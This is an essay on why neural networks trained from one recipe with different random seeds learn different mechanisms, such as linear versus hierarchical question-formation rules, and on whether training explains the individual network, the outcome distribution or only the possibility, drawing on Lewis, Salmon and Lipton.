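# What Training Explains When Identically Configured Neural Networks Learn Different Mechanisms

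## Training seeds, learned mechanisms and three things an explanation could target

Neural networks that share their training data, architecture and settings, and differ only in a random seed, sometimes learn to compute their answers in different ways. This raises a question, for philosophy of science as well as machine learning, about what researchers explain when they attribute a network's inner workings to its training. They could be explaining that particular network, the proportions of different outcomes across many training runs, or only how such an outcome can arise.

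### How training works and what the seed fixes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs a small batch of training examples through the network, and measures with a formula, the loss, how far the outputs fall from the right answers. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction of change in the weights along which the loss rises fastest, and the training program moves every weight a small step the opposite way. In symbols:

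θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights after t steps, Bₜ is the current batch, L is the loss and η is the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Nobody writes the resulting algorithm into the network, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as grown rather than built.

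The experimenter chooses the data, the architecture (the number and arrangement of layers), the objective that the loss measures, the optimizer (the exact update rule) and hyperparameters such as η. These choices are part of the *training recipe*. The recipe does not set the initial weights θ₀ or the order of the batches. Both usually come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long, random-looking sequence and always produces the same sequence from the same seed. A *run* is one execution of a recipe with one seed, and it produces one trained network. The recipe includes everything fixed before a run except the seed.

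Experiments differ in whether the seed determines the initial weights, the data order, or both. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed determines both in one set of experiments and only the initial weights in the others, where the batch order was fixed. Other researchers use separate seeds for the two.

### Equal fit, different networks

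The starting point can matter even when every run is trained toward the same low loss, because the loss depends only on outputs for the training examples. Many settings of the weights can give nearly the same outputs on those examples. If two rules agree on every training example, a network can follow either and make no errors for training to correct. The rules differ only on kinds of input that the training data left out. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test uses such inputs, chosen so that the rules give different answers.

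Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 networks to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. One possible rule is to count, accepting a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. A stricter rule also requires proper nesting, which means that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Each of the million training strings either passed both rules, like "(())", or failed both, like "()))". The string "())(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training kind. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, the networks fell mainly into two clusters, one for each rule, with a small third cluster that used only the first symbol. The networks were trained with several combinations of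 depth and other settings, so not all of the variation is due to seeds. Still, among networks with two or three layers, the seed was one of the factors that affected which rule emerged.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained small networks using one recipe and 278 seeds. The networks first learned from statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on a new task about angles, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on groups that mixed the two. The losses at the end of the first stage fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

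The networks also differed internally. Yang and Park trained two networks that did badly to imitate the internal activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output) of one that did well, and their accuracy on the mixed groups rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When the same two networks were trained to imitate the good network's outputs instead, the outputs grew more alike but accuracy on the mixed groups stayed at the floor. Comparing outputs on the original training text would have missed most of the difference between these runs. Yang and Park also could not attribute a good run to its initial weights or its data order alone. When they recombined the initial weights of ten runs with one another's data orders, a run's original score predicted neither how its initial weights would do with other data orders nor how its data order would do with other initial weights.

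### Mechanisms and two ways of explaining them

On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism consists of parts that, through their activities and organization, are responsible for some phenomenon. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the mechanical clock as an easy case, since anyone can open one and watch it work. In a neural network, the *mechanism* is the organized internal computation that produces a behavior. In a network that counts parentheses, one part might track the difference between the numbers of opening and closing parentheses while another checks whether the difference ends at zero. Since a mechanism is always responsible for a particular phenomenon, one has to name the behavior before asking for its mechanism.

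In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two aspects of causal explanation. An *etiological explanation* gives the causal history of a thing. A *constitutive explanation* gives the parts and operations that carry out a behavior now. Salmon worked mostly on the etiological aspect, and later philosophers, notably Carl Craver, developed the constitutive one. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, call these explaining "from before and from within" and illustrate them with the kidney, which regulates the concentration of the blood plasma. An etiological explanation of this capacity describes how kidneys develop in the individual, or how natural selection shaped them. A constitutive explanation describes how a kidney's filtering units and tubules work together.

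Etiological and constitutive explanations have to meet different standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an etiological explanation can cite a single cause that made a difference, as when smoking explains a case of lung cancer, and leave out everything between the cause and the effect. A constitutive explanation has to reveal at least some of the internal structure. Craver sets a stricter ideal, in which a good constitutive explanation covers all the relevant parts, activities and organization, and nothing irrelevant (2007, quoted in Baumgartner and Casini's 2025 *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*).

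Research on neural networks contains both kinds, though seldom under these names. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, has mostly given constitutive explanations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has generally prioritized describing mechanisms over explaining how and why they form. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish why a model gave a certain output on a certain input from why it developed the behavior, and they want more work on why behaviors develop. Matching these questions to Salmon's categories is an interpretation of research practice; the machine-learning authors themselves contrast static objects with processes that unfold over time.

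### Types and tokens

"Why did the model develop this behavior?" is still ambiguous, because "the model" can mean one network or a kind of network. Philosophers call the individual a token and the kind a type, terms that come from C. S. Peirce. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four words if one counts each inscription (tokens) and two if one counts distinct words (types).

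A *token network* is one trained network, with its own weights and history. A *mechanism type* is a kind of mechanism that many networks can share, such as one of the several algorithms small networks have learned for modular addition (the arithmetic of hours on a clock face). A hundred training runs produce a hundred token networks but might produce only two mechanism types.

The number of types depends partly on how finely one sorts the networks. The networks of Li and colleagues contain attention heads, components that control which input positions feed into a given computation. Among networks with heads that tracked the nesting of parentheses, 81% had heads of one kind, 9% had heads of another and 8% had both. Sorting by attention head would therefore separate networks that sorting by rule would group together.

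### One recipe, one hundred seeds

The following example and its numbers are invented, but real experiments on English grammar are broadly similar. A researcher trains networks to turn statements into yes/no questions, such as "The bird has flown" into "Has the bird flown?" Two rules fit every sentence in the training data. The *linear* rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the *hierarchical* rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The bird that can sing has flown". The hierarchical rule gives "Has the bird that can sing flown?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Can the bird that sing has flown?"

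The researcher runs one recipe with 100 seeds. All 100 networks handle the training sentences perfectly. On an OOD test with sentences like the one about the singing bird, 80 networks follow the hierarchical rule and 20, including network 17, follow the linear rule. For simplicity, suppose also that all networks that follow the same rule share one mechanism type.

An account of how training produced the linear mechanism could then have any of three targets:

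- The individual network: why is network 17 linear, when it could have been hierarchical?
- The distribution: why is the split 80 to 20, and not 50 to 50 or 100 to 0?
- The possibility: how can this recipe produce a linear network at all?

A constitutive explanation of network 17 leaves all three unexplained. Someone could know exactly which attention heads find the first auxiliary and how later layers copy it to the front without knowing why training produced that mechanism.

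Suppose instead that someone knows the whole history of network 17. Perhaps its initial weights happened to include an attention head biased toward the first auxiliary, and the early batches strengthened that head before anything in the network had begun to track clauses. All of this could be true whether 1, 20 or 99 of the hundred networks are linear, so it does not explain the split. With a hundred such histories, the researcher could count the linear networks, but the histories might only list the cases without explaining the proportion.

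The 80–20 split is instead a fact about the recipe's *outcome distribution*, the proportions in which the possible mechanisms or behaviors arise when one recipe runs with many seeds. The observed counts are only a sample from that distribution. If each seed is an independent draw and the long-run share of linear networks is one fifth, the number of linear networks in 100 runs has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so a second batch of seeds could easily give 16 or 24. An explanation of the proportion might cite the mix of sentences in the data or the depth of the network, and show that about a fifth of the starting points lead to the linear rule. But suppose network 17 is linear and network 18 is hierarchical. The split would still be 80 to 20 if they had traded outcomes, so it doesn't depend on which of them is linear. The recipe alone cannot explain why they differ either,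 because both networks share it.

An account of the proportion can also leave the possibility unexplained. The researcher might discover that adding a layer shifts the split to 60 to 40, and so learn that depth affects it, without learning how any network identifies the first auxiliary. Explaining the possibility would mean showing that the training sentences fit both rules, that the architecture can carry out the linear one, and that gradient descent can reach it from some starting weights. This would be a *how-possibly explanation*, which shows how an outcome could arise but not that it did arise that way. It would hold equally well if one network in a thousand were linear, or nine in ten, and it would not distinguish network 17 from the other 99.

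Network 17 proves that a linear network is possible, and its training history would show one way it can arise. That history would not show whether there are other ways, or which features of the recipe all of them depend on.

Researchers can switch between these targets without noticing. Biderman and colleagues describe this problem in data attribution, which tries to find the training examples most responsible for a behavior. Some methods consider what happens when the data is reshuffled and the network retrained, while others hold the actual run fixed and ask how each example affected that particular network. Biderman and colleagues point out that these are different questions and that published work often conflates them. They also note that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds is, at least implicitly, treating the details of each seed as noise to average away. That may be harmless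 in a study of the 80/20 split, but a study of network 17 needs those details because they are all that distinguishes its training from network 18's.

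## Networks trained alike that learn different grammatical rules

Real experiments have produced splits like the invented one of 80 hierarchical networks to 20 linear ones. Researchers have trained many networks on English question formation and similar tasks, changing only the seed, and found that the trained networks apply different rules to a kind of sentence that was missing from the training questions.

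### The question-formation task

Frank and Mathis proposed the task in 2007, and many later studies use the version in McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that people must have an innate bias toward rules based on sentence structure, because children rarely hear the sentences that would tell the linear and hierarchical rules apart, yet all learn to move the main-clause auxiliary. McCoy, Frank and Linzen wanted to know which kinds of neural network have such a bias.

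The sentences come from a small artificial grammar with 75 words. Each input ends with a marker indicating whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. In a typical training question, the input sentence is "the newts do see my yak who does fly". Its first auxiliary is also the main-clause auxiliary, so both rules give "do the newts see my yak who does fly?" Sentences such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" also appear in training, but only with the instruction to copy. In the OOD test, the network must turn such sentences into questions for the first time. For this example, the question begins with "do" under the hierarchical rule and "don't" under the linear rule.

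Most networks garbled some part of the longer questions, so the researchers scored only the first word. That word is enough to tell the rules apart because the researchers excluded sentences with two identical auxiliaries, and most kinds of network began with one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time. A first-word accuracy near 1 means a network moves the main-clause auxiliary, and one near 0 usually means it moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

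They trained 100 networks of each design, with the seed setting both the initial weights and the order of the examples. One design added attention to a simple recurrent network, an older type that reads a sentence word by word. Its median score on ordinary test sentences rounded to 100%. On the OOD test, its first-word accuracy ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across seeds, so some of these networks mostly followed the linear rule and others mostly followed the hierarchical one. The design also affected which rule networks followed. In another type of recurrent network, changing how attention worked lowered the median first-word accuracy from 0.78 to 0.17. The paper is mainly about such differences between designs and leaves the effect of the seed to future work.

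In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 networks from different random seeds to rewrite strings of symbols. All 50 scored above 99% on strings like those in training, but their accuracy on longer strings ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%. The network that did best on longer strings did worst on strings with repeated symbols, so the seeds can't be ranked on a single scale from good to bad.

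### A hundred copies of BERT

In both of these experiments, the researchers deliberately left certain kinds of example out of an artificial training set. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, asked whether networks would vary as much after training on ordinary English not designed to be ambiguous. They took BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and fine-tuned 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

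All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on standard test sentences, and any two gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of examples. The out-of-distribution test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets this wrong. Accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object like this ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies. On the wider category of examples where shared words mislead, it ranged from 5% to 55%.

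These copies averaged 28% in that wider category, with a standard deviation of 12 points, where guessing would give 50%. Most therefore relied on the shortcut, some much more than others. Judged by score alone, the copies do not divide between two rules as neatly as networks 17 and 18 did. However, Juneja and colleagues later found that the better and worse copies lie in separate basins of the loss, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts.

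### What in the data favors each rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (*Sometimes I am a Tree*, 2024) looked to the training data for the source of the variation. They returned to question formation with Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and trained each one from scratch for 300,000 steps. They used the same 50 seeds for each dataset in their main experiments. Every network reached 100% accuracy on questions of the same kind as those in training.

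The training questions have to fit both rules, but the sentences that the network only copies do not. Qin and colleagues varied these copied sentences. Some were *center-embedded*, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others were *right-branching*, with any extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". When the copied sentences were all right-branching, or when there were none, none of the 50 seeds produced a network with the hierarchical rule. When they were all center-embedded, the networks strongly favored that rule. The training questions were the same in every case, so the difference came from the copied sentences.

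Qin and colleagues explain this by the training objective, which rewards the networks for predicting each next word, including the words of the copied sentences. In a right-branching sentence the subject stands next to its verb, so a network can predict the verb's form from the preceding word. A center-embedded clause separates the two by a varying number of words, so the network has to keep track of which subject goes with which verb. Representing the sentence as a tree is then more efficient than relying on nearby words. This argument comes from linguistic theory. The experiment shows that center-embedded sentences favor the hierarchical rule, but not that they do so for this reason.

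The result also holds on a second task, in which the network changes a past-tense sentence to the present tense. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule gives "smiles", which agrees with "zebra", and the linear rule gives "smile", which agrees with the nearest noun, "peacocks". When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most networks did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences like this one. When the share reached half, most seeds produced networks that followed the hierarchical rule.

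Small changes in the mixture had large effects. In question formation, replacing 1% of the center-embedded copied sentences with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule noticeably less likely. With 99% right-branching sentences, networks consistently scored 0% on the OOD test, which means that they followed the linear rule. They needed the remaining center-embedded sentences to learn that rule. When the last 1% was removed, accuracy rose to about 25%, roughly what guessing would give, and the networks followed neither rule.

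### Instability within a run

Final scores leave out much of what happened in these runs. Qin and colleagues measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 steps and calculated how much it moved from one checkpoint to the next, a quantity known as total variation:

TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here Accₜ is the OOD accuracy at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints, about 150 in a full run. A network whose accuracy rose steadily from 0% to 100% would have a total variation of 1/150, or about 0.007. One whose accuracy rose or fell by 20 points at every checkpoint would have a total variation of 0.2.

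Runs with low total variation ended with OOD accuracy near 0% or near 100%, whatever the mixture of training sentences. With a mixed dataset, such as one with 10% right-branching copied sentences, some seeds settled on the linear rule and others on the hierarchical one. Many other runs never settled, and their OOD accuracy swung widely until training ended. Accuracy on questions like those in training stayed flat throughout, so someone watching only the usual measures would have seen nothing unusual.

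On the original version of the dataset, every run passed through a linear stage. All the networks scored 0% on the OOD test by the time the training loss had leveled off. Some of them began to move toward the hierarchical rule only later, after they had already learned to handle the training questions. Murty and colleagues had named this delayed change structural grokking in 2023.

This complicates the question of which rule a network learned. Stopping 2,000 steps earlier could change the answer for a run that is still swinging, though it would hardly matter for one that has settled. The number of steps is part of the training recipe, so training the same 50 seeds for longer could produce a different split.

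### Memorization, instability and commitment

The mix of sentence types affects which rule a network adopts, but whether it adopts any general rule depends on how varied the sentences are. Qin and colleagues measured variety by counting the distinct syntax trees among the copied sentences. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have different words but the same tree, so they count as one.

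They then defined the *rule commitment ratio* as the share of the 50 runs whose final OOD accuracy is above 95% or below 5%. A network above 95% almost always follows the hierarchical rule, and one below 5% almost always follows the linear rule. The ratio counts both kinds together, so it would be 100% if 40 networks were fully hierarchical and 10 fully linear. One has to look at the individual accuracies to see whether different seeds led to the same rule.

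With 50,000 questions and 50,000 center-embedded sentences to copy, the outcome changed as the number of trees grew:

- **Fewer than 5 trees:** training was stable, but the networks did not commit to a rule. They had memorized particular sentence structures.
- **About 5 to 20 trees:** OOD accuracy swung during training and varied between seeds.
- **50 trees or more:** training was stable again, and the networks reliably adopted the hierarchical rule.

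Qin and colleagues found the evidence for memorization by examining the errors more closely. They trained networks on copied sentences that all had the same tree, then sorted the out-of-distribution sentences by how many edits would turn their trees into that one. The networks applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with the same tree or a similar one, but on very different trees their accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. With five trees in training, the number of edits no longer predicted accuracy.

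The same pattern appeared when the data favored the linear rule. Right-branching sentences vary little in structure, so the researchers kept them at 99% of the copied sentences and varied the trees in the remaining 1%. The networks memorized at low diversity, became unstable at intermediate diversity and settled on the linear rule at high diversity. Diversity thus made the networks follow a general rule, and the balance of sentence types determined which one.

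The effect of the seed therefore depends on the rest of the training setup. At some settings nearly every seed leads to the same rule, while at others the seed determines which rule the network learns or whether it settles on one at all.

### Whether the variation is harmless noise

One objection is that differences between runs are mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) makes the best case for this. Jordan trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Across 60,000 full-length runs, the best network scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst on the 10,000 test images. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Their advantage on the first half came from luck with those particular images rather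 than from being better classifiers.

Jordan also estimated how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. Write err for a network's error rate on that unlimited supply, err_S for its error rate on a test set of n images, and errᵢ for whether it gets image i wrong (1 if so, 0 if not). Taking each variance over runs, an unbiased estimate is:

Var(err) ≈ n/(n − 1) × [Var(err_S) − (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(errᵢ)]

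The subtracted term is the variance expected if a network's mistakes on different images were independent. On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent mistakes would give 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points, close to the 0.033 that Jordan reports. Networks trained with different seeds therefore had practically equal accuracy on new images of the same kind.

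These results concern accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data. They agree with the grammar experiments, where the 100 copies of BERT also scored nearly the same on standard sentences. Jordan explicitly excludes test data that differ from the training data. In 1,000 runs on ImageNet, a larger image collection, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test images but 0.257 points on sketches. Jordan did not know why. The variation on sketches is still small, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs alone do not produce the much larger differences in the grammar experiments. The grammar tests also distinguish between rules that fit the training questions equally well.

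The random choice of test examples cannot explain such differences. Li and colleagues tested their parenthesis networks on 1,000 out-of-distribution strings. If mistakes were independent, this choice alone would give accuracy a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, across runs with the same settings. Yet some runs that differed only in their initial weights, or only in their data order, were more than 90 points apart.

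Mistakes that come from following a rule are correlated. In the invented example, a linear network gets every OOD question wrong and a hierarchical network gets every one right. The chance that a random network misses both of any two questions is therefore 0.2, whereas it would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if mistakes were independent. The difference, 0.16, is the covariance, and its square root is the standard deviation of true accuracy across networks, 40 points. A longer test would not shrink this standard deviation, because averaging over more sentences does not remove a difference between networks that affects every sentence.

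Equally accurate networks can also give different answers. Jordan found that, even on ordinary images, two long-trained networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of their answers. With the same seed, multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 produced almost as much disagreement, 5.14%.

### How widely the result holds

The clearest evidence that the seed alone can determine which of the two grammatical rules a network learns comes from Li and colleagues, who used Qin and colleagues' procedure to train 79 Transformers to form questions. These networks shared one configuration, differed essentially only in their seeds, and answered all ordinary questions correctly. On the OOD test they fell into a linear cluster and a hierarchical one, and their attention patterns on ordinary sentences helped predict which cluster each network fell into. In the parenthesis task, Li and colleagues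 varied initial weights and data order separately and found that the two affected OOD accuracy about equally.

The seed made little difference in some settings of the same parenthesis experiments. All the one-layer networks trained with weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, learned to count parentheses, and all the two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay learned the nesting rule. The BERT copies were also fairly consistent in five of the six HANS categories. In the category where results varied most, all 100 copies did poorly on one type of example, scoring between 0% and 4% on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers".

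Many experiments train too few networks to show such a split. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, compared several new designs on question formation and related tasks, training five networks of each and reporting the mean and standard deviation. That is reasonable for comparing designs, but if one seed in ten produces a particular rule, five runs would miss it about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A mean near one half could also come from networks that each follow one rule consistently, but not all the same one, or from networks that all waver between rules.

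Larger language models look steadier on standard measures. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to the next word. Larger models with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was also more reliable for common words than for rare ones.

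Neither study was designed to distinguish between two rules that fit the training data equally well, so neither shows that larger models always learn the same rule. Qin and colleagues caution that their results from small artificial languages may not hold for larger models or for training on many tasks at once.

Some evidence suggests that grammar remains sensitive to the seed even where other abilities are stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested training a language model on artificial strings before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the average gain on a range of tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found a similar procedure less stable, measured by how much text a model needs in order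 to learn. Some runs gained and others lost under identical settings, though one setup with a 154-million-weight model helped in all three runs.

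## The view that the individual network is what gets explained

Networks trained with the same recipe can learn different rules, and one response is to explain each network individually. On this view, an etiological explanation of a mechanism describes the history of one particular network, and other runs matter only as evidence about that history. Machine-learning researchers rarely state this view in general terms, but one can reconstruct it from a philosophical account of causal explanation and from the way much interpretability research works.

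### Explanation as information about a causal history

The philosophical account comes from David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986), which argues that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. That history contains every event on which the outcome depends, directly or through a chain of other events. A car crash might depend on an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and also on the driver's upbringing and the availability of petrol. People who name different items as "the cause" need not disagree, because they are picking out the parts that matter for their own inquiries.

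The linear rule in network 17 has a history of this kind, which includes the choice of training questions that fit both rules, the number of layers, the initial weights and every batch. One researcher might cite the ambiguous questions and another might cite an attention head that happened to favor the first auxiliary, and both could be right. On this view, features of the recipe therefore also count as causes, because they took part in this run.

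The best argument for this view is that a deployed network is a particular network, and only its own history produced its mechanism. Suppose a company builds network 17 into a writing tool, and the tool turns a customer's statement into an ungrammatical question. A single sequence of updates produced the tool's weights, so it would make the same mistake for the same reasons if the researcher had never trained the other 99 networks. The 80–20 split is a pattern across all hundred runs and had no effect on any of them.

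Lewis also has an account of general explanation, which starts from particular cases. Explaining why struck matches light means giving information about what their separate histories share, such as friction, small hot spots and the release of oxygen. The generalization can cover most cases rather than all. Likewise, an explanation of linear networks in general would describe what the histories of the 20 linear networks have in common. If they have little in common, there may be no general explanation, even if each of the 20 networks has a good one.

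### Explanations of one model

Much of mechanistic interpretability also tries to explain a single network. In circuit analysis, researchers trace which components of a trained network carry out a behavior and how information passes between them. In a well-known example, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model, works out that "Mary" should come next after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They explain this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they identify by their positions in that network. Researchers would have to repeat the search in a GPT-2 trained from another seed.

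Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic (about things that really exist in the network), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They use "model-level" to distinguish the network from the larger system around it, which might include a method for sampling words, a prompting strategy or outside tools. The term does not refer to how many seeds a researcher trains, so it does not by itself support the token view.

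Their standard for a good explanation also supports this view. An explanation E is *explanatorily faithful* to a model M, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations E gives at each layer closely match those of M. This is stricter than requiring E and M to produce the same outputs, and it ties the explanation to one network. An explanation faithful to network 17 might also be faithful to another linear network, but a researcher would have to check that network's activations to find out.

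Explanations of this kind are constitutive, so they do not by themselves imply a view about training. After explaining one network's mechanism, the natural next question is how that mechanism arose, and some data-attribution methods address it by holding the actual run fixed. But researchers need not ask it. They may be analyzing one network mainly to learn about its type, just as a biologist can dissect one frog to learn about frogs.

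### Whether a complete record explains anything

Suppose the researcher has kept a complete record of network 17's training. Adding up all T updates gives the final weights:

θ_T = θ₀ − η Σₜ ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ), with t running from 0 to T − 1

The final weights and the architecture determine the network's output for every input, including the sentence about the singing bird. The record therefore entails that network 17 follows the linear rule. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that in an ideal explanation, the event can be deduced from laws and particular facts. The record seems to meet that standard, with the update rule serving as a law.

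But entailment is too weak a test of explanation, since the final weights entail the linear rule without any of the training history. Lewis also points out, using an example from Wesley Salmon, that a deduction can include facts that played no part in causing the outcome. If nobody who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and a certain man takes them, it follows that he will not become pregnant, though the pills have nothing to do with it. The record of network 17 probably has the same fault on a large scale, since many of the updates it lists may have made no difference to which auxiliary the network moves.

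The record is also enormous. A network with a million weights, trained for 300,000 steps, would have a history of 300 billion numbers. The recipe and the seed, 17, contain the same information in a few files, because anyone could use them to repeat the run (setting aside small rounding differences between machines). Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, but they add that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the data inside it. The recipe and seed likewise compress the record without obviously making it easier to understand.

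On Lewis's account, the record still explains a great deal, because it describes the causal history accurately and in detail. Its fault is in how it presents that information. Lewis's list of ways to explain badly includes giving people more information than they can handle, or giving it in "a disorganized jumble".

*Story telling*, an essay on explanation in the historical sciences, suggests a stricter test. It distinguishes a chronicle, which only puts events in order, from a narrative, which also posits links, often causal, through which earlier events help to produce later ones. A list of 300,000 settings of the weights is a chronicle. The update rule adds links, but each one joins one complete set of weights to the next, so the reader still cannot tell which weights mattered for the linear rule. A narrative might be that early batches strengthened a head biased toward the first auxiliary,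 and that the network was soon answering the training questions so well that little gradient remained to build anything that tracks clauses. This narrative explains far more than the full record does, even though it omits nearly all of it. It could be false, and the researcher could test it by weakening that head before the first step and repeating the run with the same batches.

The answer "because of seed 17" is even less informative. Lewis discusses a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a stock example of an empty explanation. Lewis thinks this explanation conveys a little information, since it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and merchants secretly give every patient a real sleeping drug. The answer about the seed also rules out some possibilities, such as that someone changed the data or the step size for this run.

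Unlike opium, a seed has no properties that account for its effect. If a programmer added one extra random draw at the start of the program, seed 17 would give different initial weights and perhaps a hierarchical network. The philosophers Ylikoski and Kuorikoski hold that an explanation is less powerful the more it depends on exact parameter values, according to a summary in *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (2023), a paper about cosmology. Few explanations depend on an exact value as completely as one that cites the seed, because knowing what seed 17 does doesn't help predict what seed 18 will do. "The initial weights included a head that favored the first auxiliary" is a better explanation because it would apply to any seed that produces such a head.

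### Why linear and not hierarchical

A why-question often includes a contrast, and the contrast determines which parts of the history belong in the answer. Lewis gives the example of his visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. He also went because he liked places with good philosophy and plenty of trains, but that would be a wrong answer to the question of why he chose Melbourne over the others, since it would equally have been a cause of going to any of them.

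An explanation of why network 17 is linear rather than hierarchical must cite something in its actual history that would have been missing if it had turned out hierarchical. The ambiguous training questions don't meet this requirement because they would have been in its history either way, as would the architecture and the step size.

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that this condition is too weak. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still have played no part in a trip to Oxford, so it would pass Lewis's test, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton instead required the answer to cite a cause of the actual outcome that has no corresponding event in the other case. His requirement matters when the contrast is with a real network. If network 18 also began with a head that favored the first auxiliary but became hierarchical anyway, that head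 does not explain why only network 17 became linear. The researcher would have to find another difference, such as batches that strengthened the head only in network 17's run.

Contrastive questions make the token view more demanding and more useful. Their answers leave out everything the two runs share, which a complete record would include. If the seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, the runs still differ in many ways, but experiments can narrow down which differences matter. The researcher could train 50 networks from network 17's initial weights, each with a new data order. If nearly all of them were linear, the initial weights would account for most of the difference.

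In Yang and Park's experiments, neither the initial weights nor the data order alone accounted for a good run. In such a case, two runs differ because of how particular initial weights interacted with particular batches. A contrastive answer exists, but there may be no short way to state it.

Lewis thought that some contrastive questions have no answer. If a process is truly a matter of chance, the actual outcome has the same history the other outcome would have had, so nothing in that history explains why one occurred rather than the other. Networks 17 and 18 have different histories, because their seeds gave them different initial weights or batches before the first update.

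### Actual sequences and robust processes

A good narrative of network 17 still doesn't show whether the network would have become linear if its training had gone differently. Philosophers of biology distinguish two kinds of explanation here, a distinction that Brigandt's *Different Types of Explanation across Biological Fields* credits to Kim Sterelny's 1996 work. An *actual-sequence explanation* gives the series of events that led to an outcome, while a *robust-process explanation* shows why the outcome would probably have arisen even if those events had been different.

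Brigandt's example is the chicken forelimb. An actual-sequence explanation traces how the fins of fish became limbs, how digits appeared, and how their number fell from five to three. A robust-process explanation appeals to natural selection. If three particular digits worked best, selection would have favored a limb with those three, whichever of the others disappeared first. Brigandt stresses that having one explanation does not give you the other.

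The recipe in the invented example offers no robust-process explanation of why network 17 is linear, because most other seeds would have made it hierarchical. The only explanation is the actual sequence of training events, unless the outcome is robust in a narrower sense, such as holding for nearly every data order once the initial weights are fixed. The token view is therefore strongest when different seeds lead to different outcomes, especially for the rarer outcome.

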